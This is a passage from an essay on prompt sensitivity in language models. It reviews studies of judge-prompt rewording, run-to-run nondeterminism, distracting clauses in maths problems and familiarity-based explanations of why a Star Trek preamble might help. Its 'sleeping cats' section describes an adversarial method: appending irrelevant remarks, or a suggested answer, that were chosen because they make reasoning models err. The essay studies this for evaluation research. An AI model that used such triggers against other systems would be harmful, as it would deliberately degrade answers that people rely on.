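Replacing a fixed rule with a model moves the problem as well as reducing it, because the judge also works from a prompt. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, present their study partly as a response to *Flaw or Artifact?*. They had 25 judges label 880 items under two instructions with the same meaning, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Each judge saw every item four times, twice under each instruction. This allowed them to subtract the judge's disagreement with itself:

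cost of rewording = agreement between repeats − agreement between wordings

Rewording the prompt reduced how often judges gave the same answer by an average of 18.1 percentage points when they rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, 5.7 when they decided whether a statement was true, 4.5 when they chose the better of two responses, and 3.4 when they chose the more relevant of two passages. Llama 3 8B gave the same coherence rating every time it saw the same prompt twice, but only 67% of the time when the wording changed.

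The subtraction can also hide instability. In one set of runs, DeepSeek V4 Flash repeated its coherence rating 63.0% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 62.8% when it changed. The difference is close to zero because the ratings already varied so much under the same wording that rewording could do little to reduce agreement further. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions where a judge repeats its rating less than 90% of the time under the same wording.

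*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a similar result using paraphrases checked to have the same meaning. Rewording the judge models' instructions changed outcomes and, in some settings, reversed the ranking of the models being tested. The judge models varied more than the study's human annotators, and combining verdicts from several wordings reduced this variation.

These findings weaken *Flaw or Artifact?* less than they may seem to. Its judge compared each response with a reference answer, which is simpler than rating coherence, and its verdicts agreed closely with the students'. The paper also used one fixed judging prompt for each test, so changes to the wording of the judge's instructions cannot have affected the comparison between templates. The replies still show that researchers who use a judge must also measure its errors.

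The large separator effects that Su and colleagues found are harder to dismiss because all their prompts asked for the same kind of answer. Some of the answers marked wrong may have been correct but badly formatted. Counting the unreadable replies under each separator would show how many.

### The same prompt, run twice

Language models often give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, a setting that should make their output repeat exactly. Thinking Machines Lab showed this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). The researchers gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

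The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Adding 0.1 to an enormous number and then subtracting the enormous number can give 0, while subtracting the enormous number from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the program adds numbers up. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The shift in probabilities is tiny, but it can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks.

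When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order, all 1,000 texts were identical, but a test batch that had taken 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of 34% for its own version, which can also repeat a run exactly at higher temperatures.

Wording the same place name differently doesn't affect a biography's accuracy, but an early difference in a long calculation can lead to a different answer. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the batch size or the number or type of processors can alter accuracy even under greedy decoding, especially in reasoning models, because small differences can grow over their long working.

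Even a little randomness between runs matters in a 50-question test. Suppose that Llama-2-70B's results on 43 of the questions never change, whatever the message, and that the other seven are coin tosses on every run. Its score would then have a standard deviation of √(7 × 0.25) = 1.3 questions, or 2.6 points, which equals the whole spread among the 60 hand-written messages. Nobody knows whether there were seven such questions, because the study has no repeated runs of the same message. When Mistral-7B answered without showing its working, all 60 messages gave the same score on the 10-question and 25-question sets, so short answers, at least, seem to have been stable.

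### A test that could settle it

A convincing test of a fictional prompt would use several prompts, because a single captain's log can show only that this particular text helps. Any other change of wording might have done the same. The researcher would write perhaps ten starship or thriller scenes and ten plain messages of similar length, and fix them all before seeing any scores. The researcher would then run each scene with and without its fictional answer prefix, and run the empty message for comparison. If an optimizer produced any of the prompts, the final test would have to use questions that were not part of the optimization.

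The model would then answer every question several times under each prompt, on a system that records or removes run-to-run variation. Repeating the empty message would show how much two scores differ when the wording stays the same. The researcher would report how many replies the scoring program could not read, and have them checked by people who don't know which prompt produced them.

The number of questions depends on how often two prompts disagree. Let d be the true difference in accuracy and s the share of questions that only one of the two prompts gets right. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, a paired test needs about:

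n = 7.85 × (s − d²)/d²

For a difference of 3 points, d is 0.03, which gives these numbers:

| Design | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| Paired, prompts disagree on 10% of questions | about 870 |
| Paired, prompts disagree on 20% | about 1,740 |
| Paired, prompts disagree on 30% | about 2,600 |
| Different questions for each prompt, accuracy near 60% | about 4,100 per prompt |

GSM8K's 1,319 test problems are enough only if the prompts disagree on no more than about 15% of them. At 20% disagreement, 1,740 problems are needed, though repeated runs can lower that number. If the disagreement were all run-to-run noise, averaging ten runs per problem would cut it to about 175. If the disagreement arose entirely because particular wordings suit particular problems, only adding more problems would help.

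The analysis also has to treat each question, rather than each run, as one piece of evidence. Related models provide less independent evidence because they tend to share weaknesses. A gain in both Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B, for example, would count for less than a gain in models from two companies. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore grouped their 25 judge models by the company that trained them. After this grouping, only two of their four average effects were clearly larger than 2 points, the minimum they had set for an effect to matter in practice.

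A test that finds no effect may have been too small to detect one. In 36 of their 87 usable comparisons, Bellibatlu and colleagues measured an effect smaller than the smallest one the comparison could have detected, and they call these comparisons uninformative. If two prompts are tested on 50 questions and their results differ on 20% of them, the test can reliably detect only a score difference of about 17 points. A small test that found no benefit from a starship scene therefore wouldn't rule one out.

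## Changing the story inside a mathematics problem

A writer can add a starship to a mathematics problem in two ways. One is to put a scene around the problem and leave the problem itself unchanged, as Llama-2-70B did with its captain's log. The other is to move the problem's own characters and objects onto the ship. Researchers have studied the second kind of change much more than the first, but their results may not apply to the Star Trek prompt because the two changes give the model different work to do.

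### One problem, four versions

The problem about Aku's cookies shows the difference. The correct answer is 15 in every row.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Aku invites four friends to his tenth birthday. His mother buys three packages of 25 cookies, and the children share all the cookies equally. How many does each child eat? |
| Starship preamble | The ship is drifting towards an anomaly, and the captain urgently needs your calculation. Aku invites four friends to his tenth birthday… (the rest is unchanged) |
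| New names and setting | Lieutenant Vela invites four friends to her promotion party. The ship's cook brings three crates of 25 ration bars, and the officers share all the bars equally. How many does each officer eat? |
| One irrelevant sentence | Aku invites four friends to his tenth birthday. His mother buys three packages of 25 cookies. Five of the cookies are a little smaller than the rest. The children share all the cookies equally. How many does each child eat? |

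To solve any of these problems, a model has to translate the text into operations and then carry them out. The preamble doesn't change the translation, because every number is in the same sentence as before. It might still change the model's reply, for instance by making the working longer or shorter.

When the names and setting change, the model has to extract the same operations from different sentences and needs slightly different background knowledge. In the ship version, it must infer that a lieutenant is one of "the officers", just as Aku is one of "the children". The irrelevant sentence adds a number that looks usable. A model that subtracts the five smaller cookies before dividing gets 70 ÷ 5 = 14.

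### New names and new numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) at Apple ran the best-known experiment on such changes. In *GSM-Symbolic*, they turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template in 50 ways to make 50 versions of the same 100-question test. They ran 25 models on every version, with eight solved examples and chain of thought.

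When Mirzadeh and colleagues changed only the names (of people, places, foods and currencies), scores varied from version to version, but the original score was usually near the middle of the range. When they changed the numbers, scores fell on average and varied more. When they changed both, Gemma-2-9B averaged 79.1%, compared with 87% on the original problems, and its highest and lowest scores were more than 12 points apart. They took such drops as a sign that the models imitate solutions from their training data instead of reasoning.

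Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov raised two objections in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts). The first is that chance alone moves a score on 100 questions by several points, so scores should vary somewhat between versions. When they tested each model separately, only three of the 25 did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better. Comparing groups of seven less closely related models gave weak evidence of a general decline.

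Ivanova and colleagues' second objection is that the new numbers were larger. The original problem behind Mirzadeh and colleagues' example template has 62 toys, but the template draws the total from between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that this change lowers the chance of Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, getting all three calculations right from 86.6% to 82.1%. The model's measured drop over all the templates was 5.9 points. For Llama-3-8B, they estimated a drop of less than one point. Both estimates come from a single template, so they show that larger numbers could matter, but not how much they did.

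Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered this possibility and rejected it. They checked the equations in Gemma-2-9B's replies and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. This small difference grows over several steps. If a problem takes four steps and any error makes the answer wrong, the share of problems without an error falls from 95.7% to 93.4%. The extra arithmetic errors would then account for about two of the eight points that this model lost.

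In a later version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that a student who understands a problem will solve it again when the name Aku is changed to Maria, so a model that reasons should solve every renamed version of a problem it has solved. Gemma-2-9B got some of the renamed versions wrong. Both sides can be right, because this argument is about consistency rather than accuracy.

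The most careful reanalysis so far is by Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. They reran 20 of the open models and used a statistical model that allows each template its own level of difficulty, so that a problem and its variants are not treated as unrelated questions. Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change. The researchers then measured how heavy the numbers in each problem are:

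γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

The sum includes every whole number written in digits in the problem. Aku's problem has only one, 25, so γ is 1.4. With packages of 250 cookies, γ would be 2.4. The new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, and after the researchers adjusted for this, the change remained significant in only four of the eight models.

Długosz and colleagues also rewrote the solved examples in the prompt in four ways, two in ordinary language and two as short computer programs. For five of the eight models, the difference between old and new problems was no longer significant with any of the four versions. So the measured effect of a new story depends partly on how the rest of the prompt is worded. All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none is recent.

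### Sentences that should not matter

Irrelevant sentences reduce accuracy more than new names do, at least in the older studies. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added such sentences to school mathematics problems and reported that accuracy fell dramatically. They also found that telling the model to ignore irrelevant information recovered some of the loss, so part of the problem may have been that the models treated every sentence as relevant.

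Mirzadeh and colleagues made a similar test, called GSM-NoOp, by adding a clause to problems that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. The table gives accuracy for some of the models they tested.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
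| Gemma-2-9B-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that these drops are statistically significant for all 25 models. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama-3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

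Some of these may not have been mistakes. A person might wonder why the problem mentions the small kiwis and decide that they don't count. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tested this explanation with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original clauses are not public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones, of which 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of those to be truly irrelevant. In one of the rejected clauses, three of a basketball player's baskets had turned out to be worth two points instead of three. This changes the total, so a model is right to use it.

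The models' accuracy fell about as far as in 2024 when all 945 clauses were used, but by at most two points, which was not statistically significant, when only the 117 that passed were used. GPT-4o was the same version that Mirzadeh and colleagues had tested, so its smaller drop must be due to the choice of clauses rather than progress in the models.

This result comes from only 117 questions, so the test could easily have missed a loss of three or four points. A language model also did the filtering, and it probably kept the sentences that language models easily ignore. That concern is slightly weaker because the losses were still not significant when Claude Opus did the judging and passed 36% of the clauses instead of 12%. At least one error in the 2024 study did not come from a reasonable reading of the problem. The problem asked what a customer should pay now and mentioned that prices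 had been 10% lower last year. o1-preview took 10% off the current prices and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

Other recent work suggests that irrelevant details still distract smaller models. *DAGGER* (2026) added irrelevant sentences to problems in Bangla, and Qwen2.5-3B's score fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set. Models trained to reason did much better but still lost between 14.2 and 19.9 points, while using about five times as many tokens. Sentences about related people or things did the most harm, as if Aku's problem also gave the number of cookies his cousin had. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that irrelevant material affected both the steps that models chose and the arithmetic within them.

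An extra sentence also makes the problem longer, and length alone might reduce a model's accuracy. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) separates the two effects by padding problems to the same length. The padding changed accuracy by only 0.4 points when the model answered directly and 1.6 points when it wrote out its working. The meaning of a distracting clause is therefore a likelier cause of large losses than its length.

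### The sleeping cats

The studies above add sentences that belong to the story. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) instead adds an unrelated remark after the problem: "Interesting fact: cats sleep most of their lives". The paper reports that this more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. According to The Decoder's *"Cat attack" on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is*, the error rate of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, rose from 1.5% to 4.5% with three added texts: the remark about cats, some general financial advice, and the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?"

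Errors tripled, as the headlines said, but accuracy fell by only three percentage points. Unlike the sentence about cats, the question about 175 is not entirely irrelevant, because it suggests an answer. How much of the rise is due to the texts also depends on how the researchers counted errors. If a problem counts as failed when any of the three texts leads to a wrong answer, the model gets three chances to fail. With a 1.5% error rate each time, it would fail at least once on about 4.4% of problems even if the texts had no effect. This way of counting would not inflate the doubling reported for the cat sentence alone.

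Rajeev and colleagues also chose their texts because they caused errors, so an ordinary remark about cats or starships would probably cause fewer. The effect on reply length may matter more in practice. According to The Decoder, 42% of the replies from a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output were at least 50% longer than they were without the added text.

### Problems in unfamiliar settings

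Changing the whole setting of a problem, not only its names, seems to lower accuracy slightly. *Lost in Cultural Translation* (2025) adapted GSM8K problems to six other cultures, keeping the mathematics the same, and tested 14 models from seven companies. The drop in accuracy ranged from 0.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 5.9% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Few of the errors were about culture itself. Of 18,887 errors, 4.0% concerned currency and 4.5% family relationships, while 54.7% were errors of mathematical reasoning and 34.5% were calculation errors. The paper suggests several causes, including unfamiliar references and names that the model splits into more tokens. Another possibility is that the models saw the original problems in training, in which case any rewriting would remove that advantage, whether or not the new setting was familiar. To separate this effect from that of an unfamiliar setting,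 a researcher would also have to move the problems to a different but equally familiar one. The names-only versions of GSM-Symbolic come close to this, and average accuracy barely changed on them.

There doesn't seem to be a controlled study that retells ordinary school problems as fantasy or science fiction. *Creativity or Brute Force?* (2025) comes closest, but it works in the opposite direction. It used OpenAI's o3 to restate 30 hard brainteasers, which are usually told as little stories, in the dry style of a mathematics competition. The researchers corrected six restatements that had left something out. All three models tested (o3, DeepSeek-R1 and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output) solved more of the problems in their restated form.

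So a story can make a hard problem harder, but the experiment doesn't show that the style caused the added difficulty. Restating a puzzle requires working out what has to be solved, which is the translation step from the cookie example, and o3 had done part of that work before the test began. The sample of thirty puzzles was also very small.

The strongest models already solve ordinary word problems so reliably that a new setting can hardly improve their results. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) reports that o3 solved all 213 problems in one set on each of five attempts. It also gave acceptable answers in all 240 attempts at 48 problems from mathematics education. The story mattered in problems that require thinking about the real situation as well as calculating. On these, the share of acceptable answers rose from 51% for GPT-3.5 to 80% for GPT-5. Some of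 the problems made no sense, yet o3 gave solutions to 29% of them. For example, a model would make this mistake if it was told about Aku's cookies, asked for his mother's age, and replied with a number.

Problems of this realistic kind could be harder to interpret in an invented world, because the reader has to guess which everyday facts still hold. For example, a bus that carries 40 people must make a whole number of trips, but people in a story with teleporters might not need a bus. Most GSM8K problems don't raise this difficulty.

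### What this means for the Star Trek prompt

These studies give no reason to expect an invented setting inside a problem to help. New names make little difference on average, unfamiliar settings lower scores by between almost nothing and about six points, and the largest drops come from sentences that lead the model to use an extra number. But Battle and Gollapudi's Star Trek prompt left the problems in their original words.

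Rewritten stories are therefore weak evidence for or against an effect from a fictional preamble. A preamble leaves the problem's wording in place, so it can't lower a score the way a cultural rewrite can, by removing wording familiar from training. The request to plot a course through turbulence also contains no quantities, whereas an irrelevant clause about small kiwis adds a number that the model may subtract. If a captain's log had any effect, it would more likely come through the way the model writes its reply, which the story studies don't vary.

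The inference also fails in reverse. If a later test found that the starship preamble raised accuracy by three points, it would not follow that teachers or developers should turn Aku into Lieutenant Vela, because the new story might introduce ambiguities that lower accuracy by more than that.

The padding and the sleeping cats are better comparisons because both add text without changing the original problem. The padding made almost no difference, and the cat sentence did some harm. However, neither is fiction, and the cat sentence came after the problem, while the captain's log came before the model's working. The Star Trek prompt also failed to beat an empty message on new questions. Together, these results make a large benefit unlikely, but a small effect in either direction is still possible.

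A researcher could measure both kinds of change at once by crossing them. Each problem would appear in its original form and as a starship story, and each form would appear with and without the preamble. The figures here are invented:

| | No preamble | Starship preamble |
|---|---|---|
| Original problem | 80% | 81% |
| Starship story | 77% | 82% |

In this example, the preamble raises the score by one point on the original problems and by five on the starship stories. The story lowers the score by three points without the preamble and raises it by one with the preamble. Such a result would mean the model does best when the scene and the problem match. An experiment that changed only one of them could not show this. Battle and Gollapudi's study covers only the top row, and the studies of rewritten problems cover only the left-hand column.

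## Explanations from training text: familiar wording and implied characters

Framing a prompt as a captain's log gives a model no information about how to divide cookies among five children. If the framing still improved the model's arithmetic, the reason might lie in the text the model learned from. One explanation is that models do better with wording that resembles this text. Another is that a model continues whatever kind of document the prompt suggests, so a scene with capable officers leads to capable work.

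There may be little to explain about the Star Trek prompt, because it did not keep its lead over the hand-written messages on new questions. But both explanations also apply to prompts in general, and researchers have tested some of their claims directly.

### The case for familiar wording

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some wordings are much more common than others in a model's training text.
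2. A model handles a task better when the prompt resembles text that was common in training.
3. Perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model, shows how familiar the text is.
4. Therefore, among prompts that ask for the same thing, those with lower perplexity should score higher.

Perplexity comes from the probabilities that the model gives to each token of a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ))

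Here N is the number of tokens and p(wᵢ) is the probability of token i given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10, as though the model were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time.

Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) provide the main evidence in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*. They wrote a few prompts for each task and used GPT-3 and a translation program to paraphrase them, producing about 100 to 180 prompts per task. They then measured each prompt's perplexity and accuracy on 1,000 examples, using three sizes of Meta's OPT and the multilingual model Bloom. When sorting news articles by topic, the largest OPT model scored 41% with "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71% with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?"

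The table gives the correlation between perplexity and accuracy. The explanation predicts negative numbers.

| Task | OPT-175B | Bloom |
|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | −0.77 | −0.44 |
| News topics (Newspop) | −0.20 | −0.59 |
| Encyclopedia topics | −0.51 | −0.35 |
| Emotions in short texts | −0.30 | −0.48 |
| Grammatical or ungrammatical sentences | −0.04 | −0.25 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.18 | −0.20 |
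| Film reviews | 0.14 | −0.08 |

Most of the correlations are negative, but they vary greatly in strength. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance it accounts for, so perplexity accounts for about 59% of the variance in OPT's accuracy on AG News but only 4% on Newspop, although both tasks consist of sorting news.

Another of their results counts against premise 2. OPT and Bloom shared, on average, seven of their ten most familiar prompts (those with the lowest perplexity), but only three of the ten with the highest accuracy. If familiarity were the main reason a prompt works, two models for which the same prompts are familiar should also do best with the same prompts.

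Premise 3 also has a weakness. Gonen and colleagues first looked for their AG News prompts in OPT's training text and found only 9 of the 108, so they used perplexity instead. But a prompt can have low perplexity because of features that help the model in other ways. In a word-translation test, prompts that put the words in quotation marks had lower perplexity and better scores, but an opening quotation mark also indicates that a single word should come next. Among the prompts with quotation marks, the correlation between perplexity and score was weaker (−0.28 to −0.38) than among all the prompts together (−0.44 to −0.48 for OPT).

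Choosing the three prompts with the lowest perplexity modestly raised average accuracy over the hand-written prompts, by 1.8 points for OPT and 2.3 for Bloom. But on AG News, it lowered Bloom's accuracy from 63.5% to 51.0%.

*Monotonic Paraphrasing Improves Generalization of Language Model Prompting* (2024), a later test, reports that lower perplexity went with higher accuracy on most tasks in two models, but not on AG News, which had been the best case for the explanation. It suggests that precise wording matters more there because the model has to choose among four topics. That may be right, but precise wording can also be unusual, so a user could not tell in advance whether to prefer the familiar wording or the exact one.

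### Familiar questions and familiar answers

A prompt, a task or an answer can be familiar to a model. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of each kind of familiarity separately on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They chose tasks with one correct result, where familiarity should make no difference. One task used a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet.

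The familiarity of the answer had the largest and most consistent effects. GPT-4 decoded 51% of encoded messages when the result was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. It correctly reversed lists of words 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% of the time when it was not.

The familiarity of the input mattered less. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of ordinary sentences in the cipher and 11% of improbable ones. Input familiarity had no statistically significant effect on GPT-4 in three other tasks, including reversing a list. The exception was a memory test, in which GPT-4 gave the right birthday for 99% of the most often mentioned public figures and 23% of the least mentioned. McCoy and colleagues conclude that input familiarity matters most when a task depends on that particular input having appeared in the training data.

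This makes it hard to explain the effect of the captain's log by familiarity. The preamble changes only the input, so the answer to Aku's problem is still 15, which is no rarer than before. The model also doesn't need to recall anything about starships to divide 75 by 5.

Training models to reason has weakened some of these effects without removing them. In a follow-up on OpenAI's first reasoning model, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy and colleagues found that o1 decoded 47% of the least probable messages and 92% of the most probable. It did about equally well on common and rare versions of most tasks. But when they made sorting harder by using only words beginning with "i", o1 put the words into alphabetical order more reliably than into reverse order. It formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words, but used far more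 tokens for the second letters. Since o1 is two years old, the size of these effects in current models is uncertain.

One experiment in *Embers of Autoregression* is closer to the starship preamble, because it added a sentence before an arithmetic problem. The models had to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much better when told at the start of the prompt that the task was a temperature conversion. McCoy and colleagues used numbers above 500 that were not multiples of 10, so the models were less likely to have memorized the answers.

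That supports the idea that naming a familiar setting can help with a calculation. But the setting named was one where people normally do that calculation, and people don't normally work out how to divide cookies in a captain's log. Both models also did significantly better when the prompt began with the control sentence, "In this task, you must return an answer based on an input", than with no added sentence, even though the control sentence adds no information. So if a starship scene ever raises a score, an uninformative sentence in the same place might raise it too.

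### Rewording the mathematics itself

None of the tasks Gonen and colleagues used involved mathematics. Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026) tested mathematics in *Adam's Law* by rewording GSM8K problems. GPT-4o-mini wrote ten versions of each problem in common, simple words and ten in rarer, more complex ones. A program estimated how common each version's wording was by taking the geometric mean of its word frequencies, then picked the most and least common versions. Three annotators checked that both meant the same as the original, and all three agreed on 738 problems.

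| Model | Rare wording | Common wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.7% | 68.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.6% | 71.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.5% | 88.8% |

A gain of eight points is large for a change that preserves meaning, and it was about the same in all three models. On common-sense questions, the gain from the common wording was only about two points.

The eight-point difference may partly reflect difficulty rather than word frequency. GPT-4o-mini was told to use simpler words as well as more common ones, and by a standard readability formula, the rare versions require about two more years of schooling. Lu and colleagues reply that frequency and complexity are only weakly correlated across their sentences. But the eight points came from comparing two versions of each problem, and a weak correlation across different problems does not remove the difference in difficulty between those versions.

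Some of the results are also surprising. Lu and colleagues report that the models solved every problem in the common wording that they had solved in the rare wording. Each model therefore gained about 60 correct answers and lost none, whereas other tests of small changes usually find answers switching in both directions. DeepSeek-V3 also scored 17 points lower than Llama-3.3-70B, despite being nearly ten times its size. A scoring program that misread some replies could produce a gap like that. To check the finding, researchers would need to repeat the experiment, running each original and reworded problem several times.

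Some evidence that seems to support the familiarity account compares different problems rather than different wordings of the same problem. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models with Intrinsic Exploration* (2025) found a significant correlation between a mathematics problem's perplexity and how often models solve it. This does not show that rewording a problem would make it easier, because problems about unusual mathematics are likely to be harder as well as less familiar.

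A small change in the prompt can also do great damage for reasons other than unfamiliar text. *One Token Away from Collapse*, a 2026 paper, examines cases in which a slight restriction on the reply makes instruction-tuned models give much poorer answers. It reports that the poor answers did not have lower perplexity than full answers written under the same restriction, as they should have if the models were simply falling back on familiar text. Models without instruction tuning showed no such drop in quality. The paper attributes the damage mainly to how the tuned models plan a reply, with unfamiliar text as a secondary cause.

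### Is a captain's log familiar text here?

A model trained on the internet should find each word of "Captain's Log, Stardate" easy to predict from the one before, because the phrase opens many Star Trek episodes, scripts and parodies. But premise 2 concerns how well a prompt fits its task. Gonen and colleagues included the question when they calculated perplexity in order to tie the prompt to the task.

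An average over the whole prompt can mislead when part of it is a cliché. Suppose a 50-token problem has a perplexity of 12, and a writer puts a conventional 50-token starship scene with a perplexity of 3 in front of it. The problem is harder to predict after the scene, so its own perplexity rises to 14. The perplexity of the whole prompt is the square root of 3 × 14, or about 6.5. By this measure the prompt has become almost twice as familiar, although the problem itself has become less predictable.

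The position of the log makes the mismatch worse. In Battle and Gollapudi's template, the captain's log came after the problem, at the start of the model's reply. A sentence about approaching an anomaly is most likely to be followed by more story. Llama-2-70B had to switch from the log to an unrelated calculation, and it still solved about half the evaluation problems. The log also contains the placeholder "[insert date here]", which would be out of place in a real script.

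The familiarity account does not clearly predict that the Star Trek prompt should do well, because Gonen and colleagues restricted their claim to fluent prompts that describe the task, and the starship message describes a different task. Battle and Gollapudi published no perplexities, but anyone with access to Llama-2-70B could calculate them. It would be more informative to compare the perplexity of a correct solution after the log with its perplexity after a plain opening.

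Familiar wording doesn't explain the other winning prompts any better. One begins with a stray "[28]" and "Prefix #9", and the thriller contains the ungrammatical phrase "an important higher-ups". "Solve the following math problem" is surely a more familiar way to introduce a mathematics problem than either prompt, but messages containing it scored lower than the optimizer's winners on the optimization set.

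### The case for implied characters

The other explanation concerns who seems to be writing. The pseudonymous writer janus gave an influential version of the idea in the essay *Simulators* (2022), which describes a language model as a simulator that can produce many different characters without being any one of them. Shanahan and colleagues (2023), in *Role play with large language models*, describe the behaviour of chatbots in similar terms, as playing a part. Neither work was about captain's logs and arithmetic. Applied to them, the argument runs as follows:

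1. Training text includes work by careful and careless writers, and a model learns to continue both.
2. The prompt contains clues about who is writing and in what kind of document, and the model's continuation fits those clues.
3. A scene with competent officers or an urgent mission suggests careful, successful problem-solving.
4. That carefulness extends to arithmetic that has nothing to do with the scene.
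5. Therefore, the scene raises the model's score in mathematics.

A simple formula makes the idea more exact. Let c stand for a kind of writer:

p(correct | prompt) = Σ p(c | prompt) × p(correct | c)

Suppose there are only two kinds of writers, careful ones who solve 80% of the problems and careless ones who solve 50%. If a plain prompt makes the model write like the careful kind 60% of the time, the model scores 68%. If a starship scene raises that share to 80%, the score rises to 74%. Under this formula, no scene can push the score above 80%, because a scene only changes how often the model writes like each kind.

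The formula also suggests why such effects might shrink. Companies now train their chat models to answer as a competent assistant whatever the prompt. If the share of careful writing is already 95%, the score is 78.5%, and a perfect scene could add only 1.5 points. These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that models contain such a mixture, but the account fits the weak effects of encouragement and roles on recent models.

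### How far the evidence supports each step

The experiments with personas give good evidence that models adapt to a suggested writer (premise 2), most visibly when the role was a poet's.

*How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* offers a related explanation that doesn't involve characters. It borrows the term "frame" from linguistics, where it means the background situation against which people understand a word or sentence. It also uses "salience" for the information that a prompt emphasizes. In one experiment, three small models classified pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The prompts emphasized one of these relations, while the sentence pairs stayed the same.

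Prompts that stressed one kind of answer shifted the models' judgements toward it, which sometimes raised overall accuracy and sometimes lowered it. Mistral-7B recognized 19% of the contradictions with a neutral prompt and 45% with a prompt that stressed contradiction, and its overall accuracy rose from 62% to 71%. With a prompt that stressed uncertainty, Qwen3-4B recognized more of the pairs with no clear relation (97% instead of 89%), but its overall accuracy fell from 86% to 75%.

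Framing had less effect on questions with a specific answer. In another experiment, the models answered questions by combining facts from several sentences. The prompts presented the task as a direct question, a search for supporting facts, a chain of linked facts or a comparison. Mistral-7B gave exactly correct answers to between 40% and 43% of the questions, depending on the framing. Qwen3-4B did so for between 58.5% and 60%, but for only 52.5% when the prompt treated every question as a comparison.

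Arithmetic resembles this second experiment more than the first. A frame can easily tip a doubtful judgement towards "contradiction", but it can't tip a calculation towards 15 in the same way. The prompts in this study also told the models explicitly what to look for, and each frame had only one wording. The results therefore show that a prompt can redirect attention, but not whether an invented scene could do so without mentioning the task.

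The step from a competent scene to careful work (premise 3) is much weaker. A captain's log usually records events and rarely shows any working. Adventure series depend on things going wrong, so the surrounding stories are full of faulty readings and failed plans. In this log, the captain even announces success before the calculation starts, which is not cautious. In the thriller, a person working to save a life might check every step or might rush.

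This explanation is too flexible to account for the result unless its supporters say beforehand which characters will help. If Llama-2-70B had done badly on the optimization set, someone could have used the same explanation, saying that urgency suggests haste and that captains leave arithmetic to others.

Premise 4, that general competence extends to unrelated arithmetic, has been tested most directly, and the results are discouraging. Zheng and colleagues tried skilled occupations and found no significant gain on exam questions. Khan and colleagues found lower scores when they replaced "expert" with "amateur", but this supports the premise only weakly because they changed prompts already picked for their high scores.

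### What the press was told

Battle gave New Scientist an explanation that combines the two accounts. Government Technology's *Can AI-Written Prompts Yield More Accurate Math Answers?*, a reprint of the magazine's article, quotes him as saying "There's a lot of Star Trek references on the Internet". He suggested that Star Trek might appear more often with correct information.

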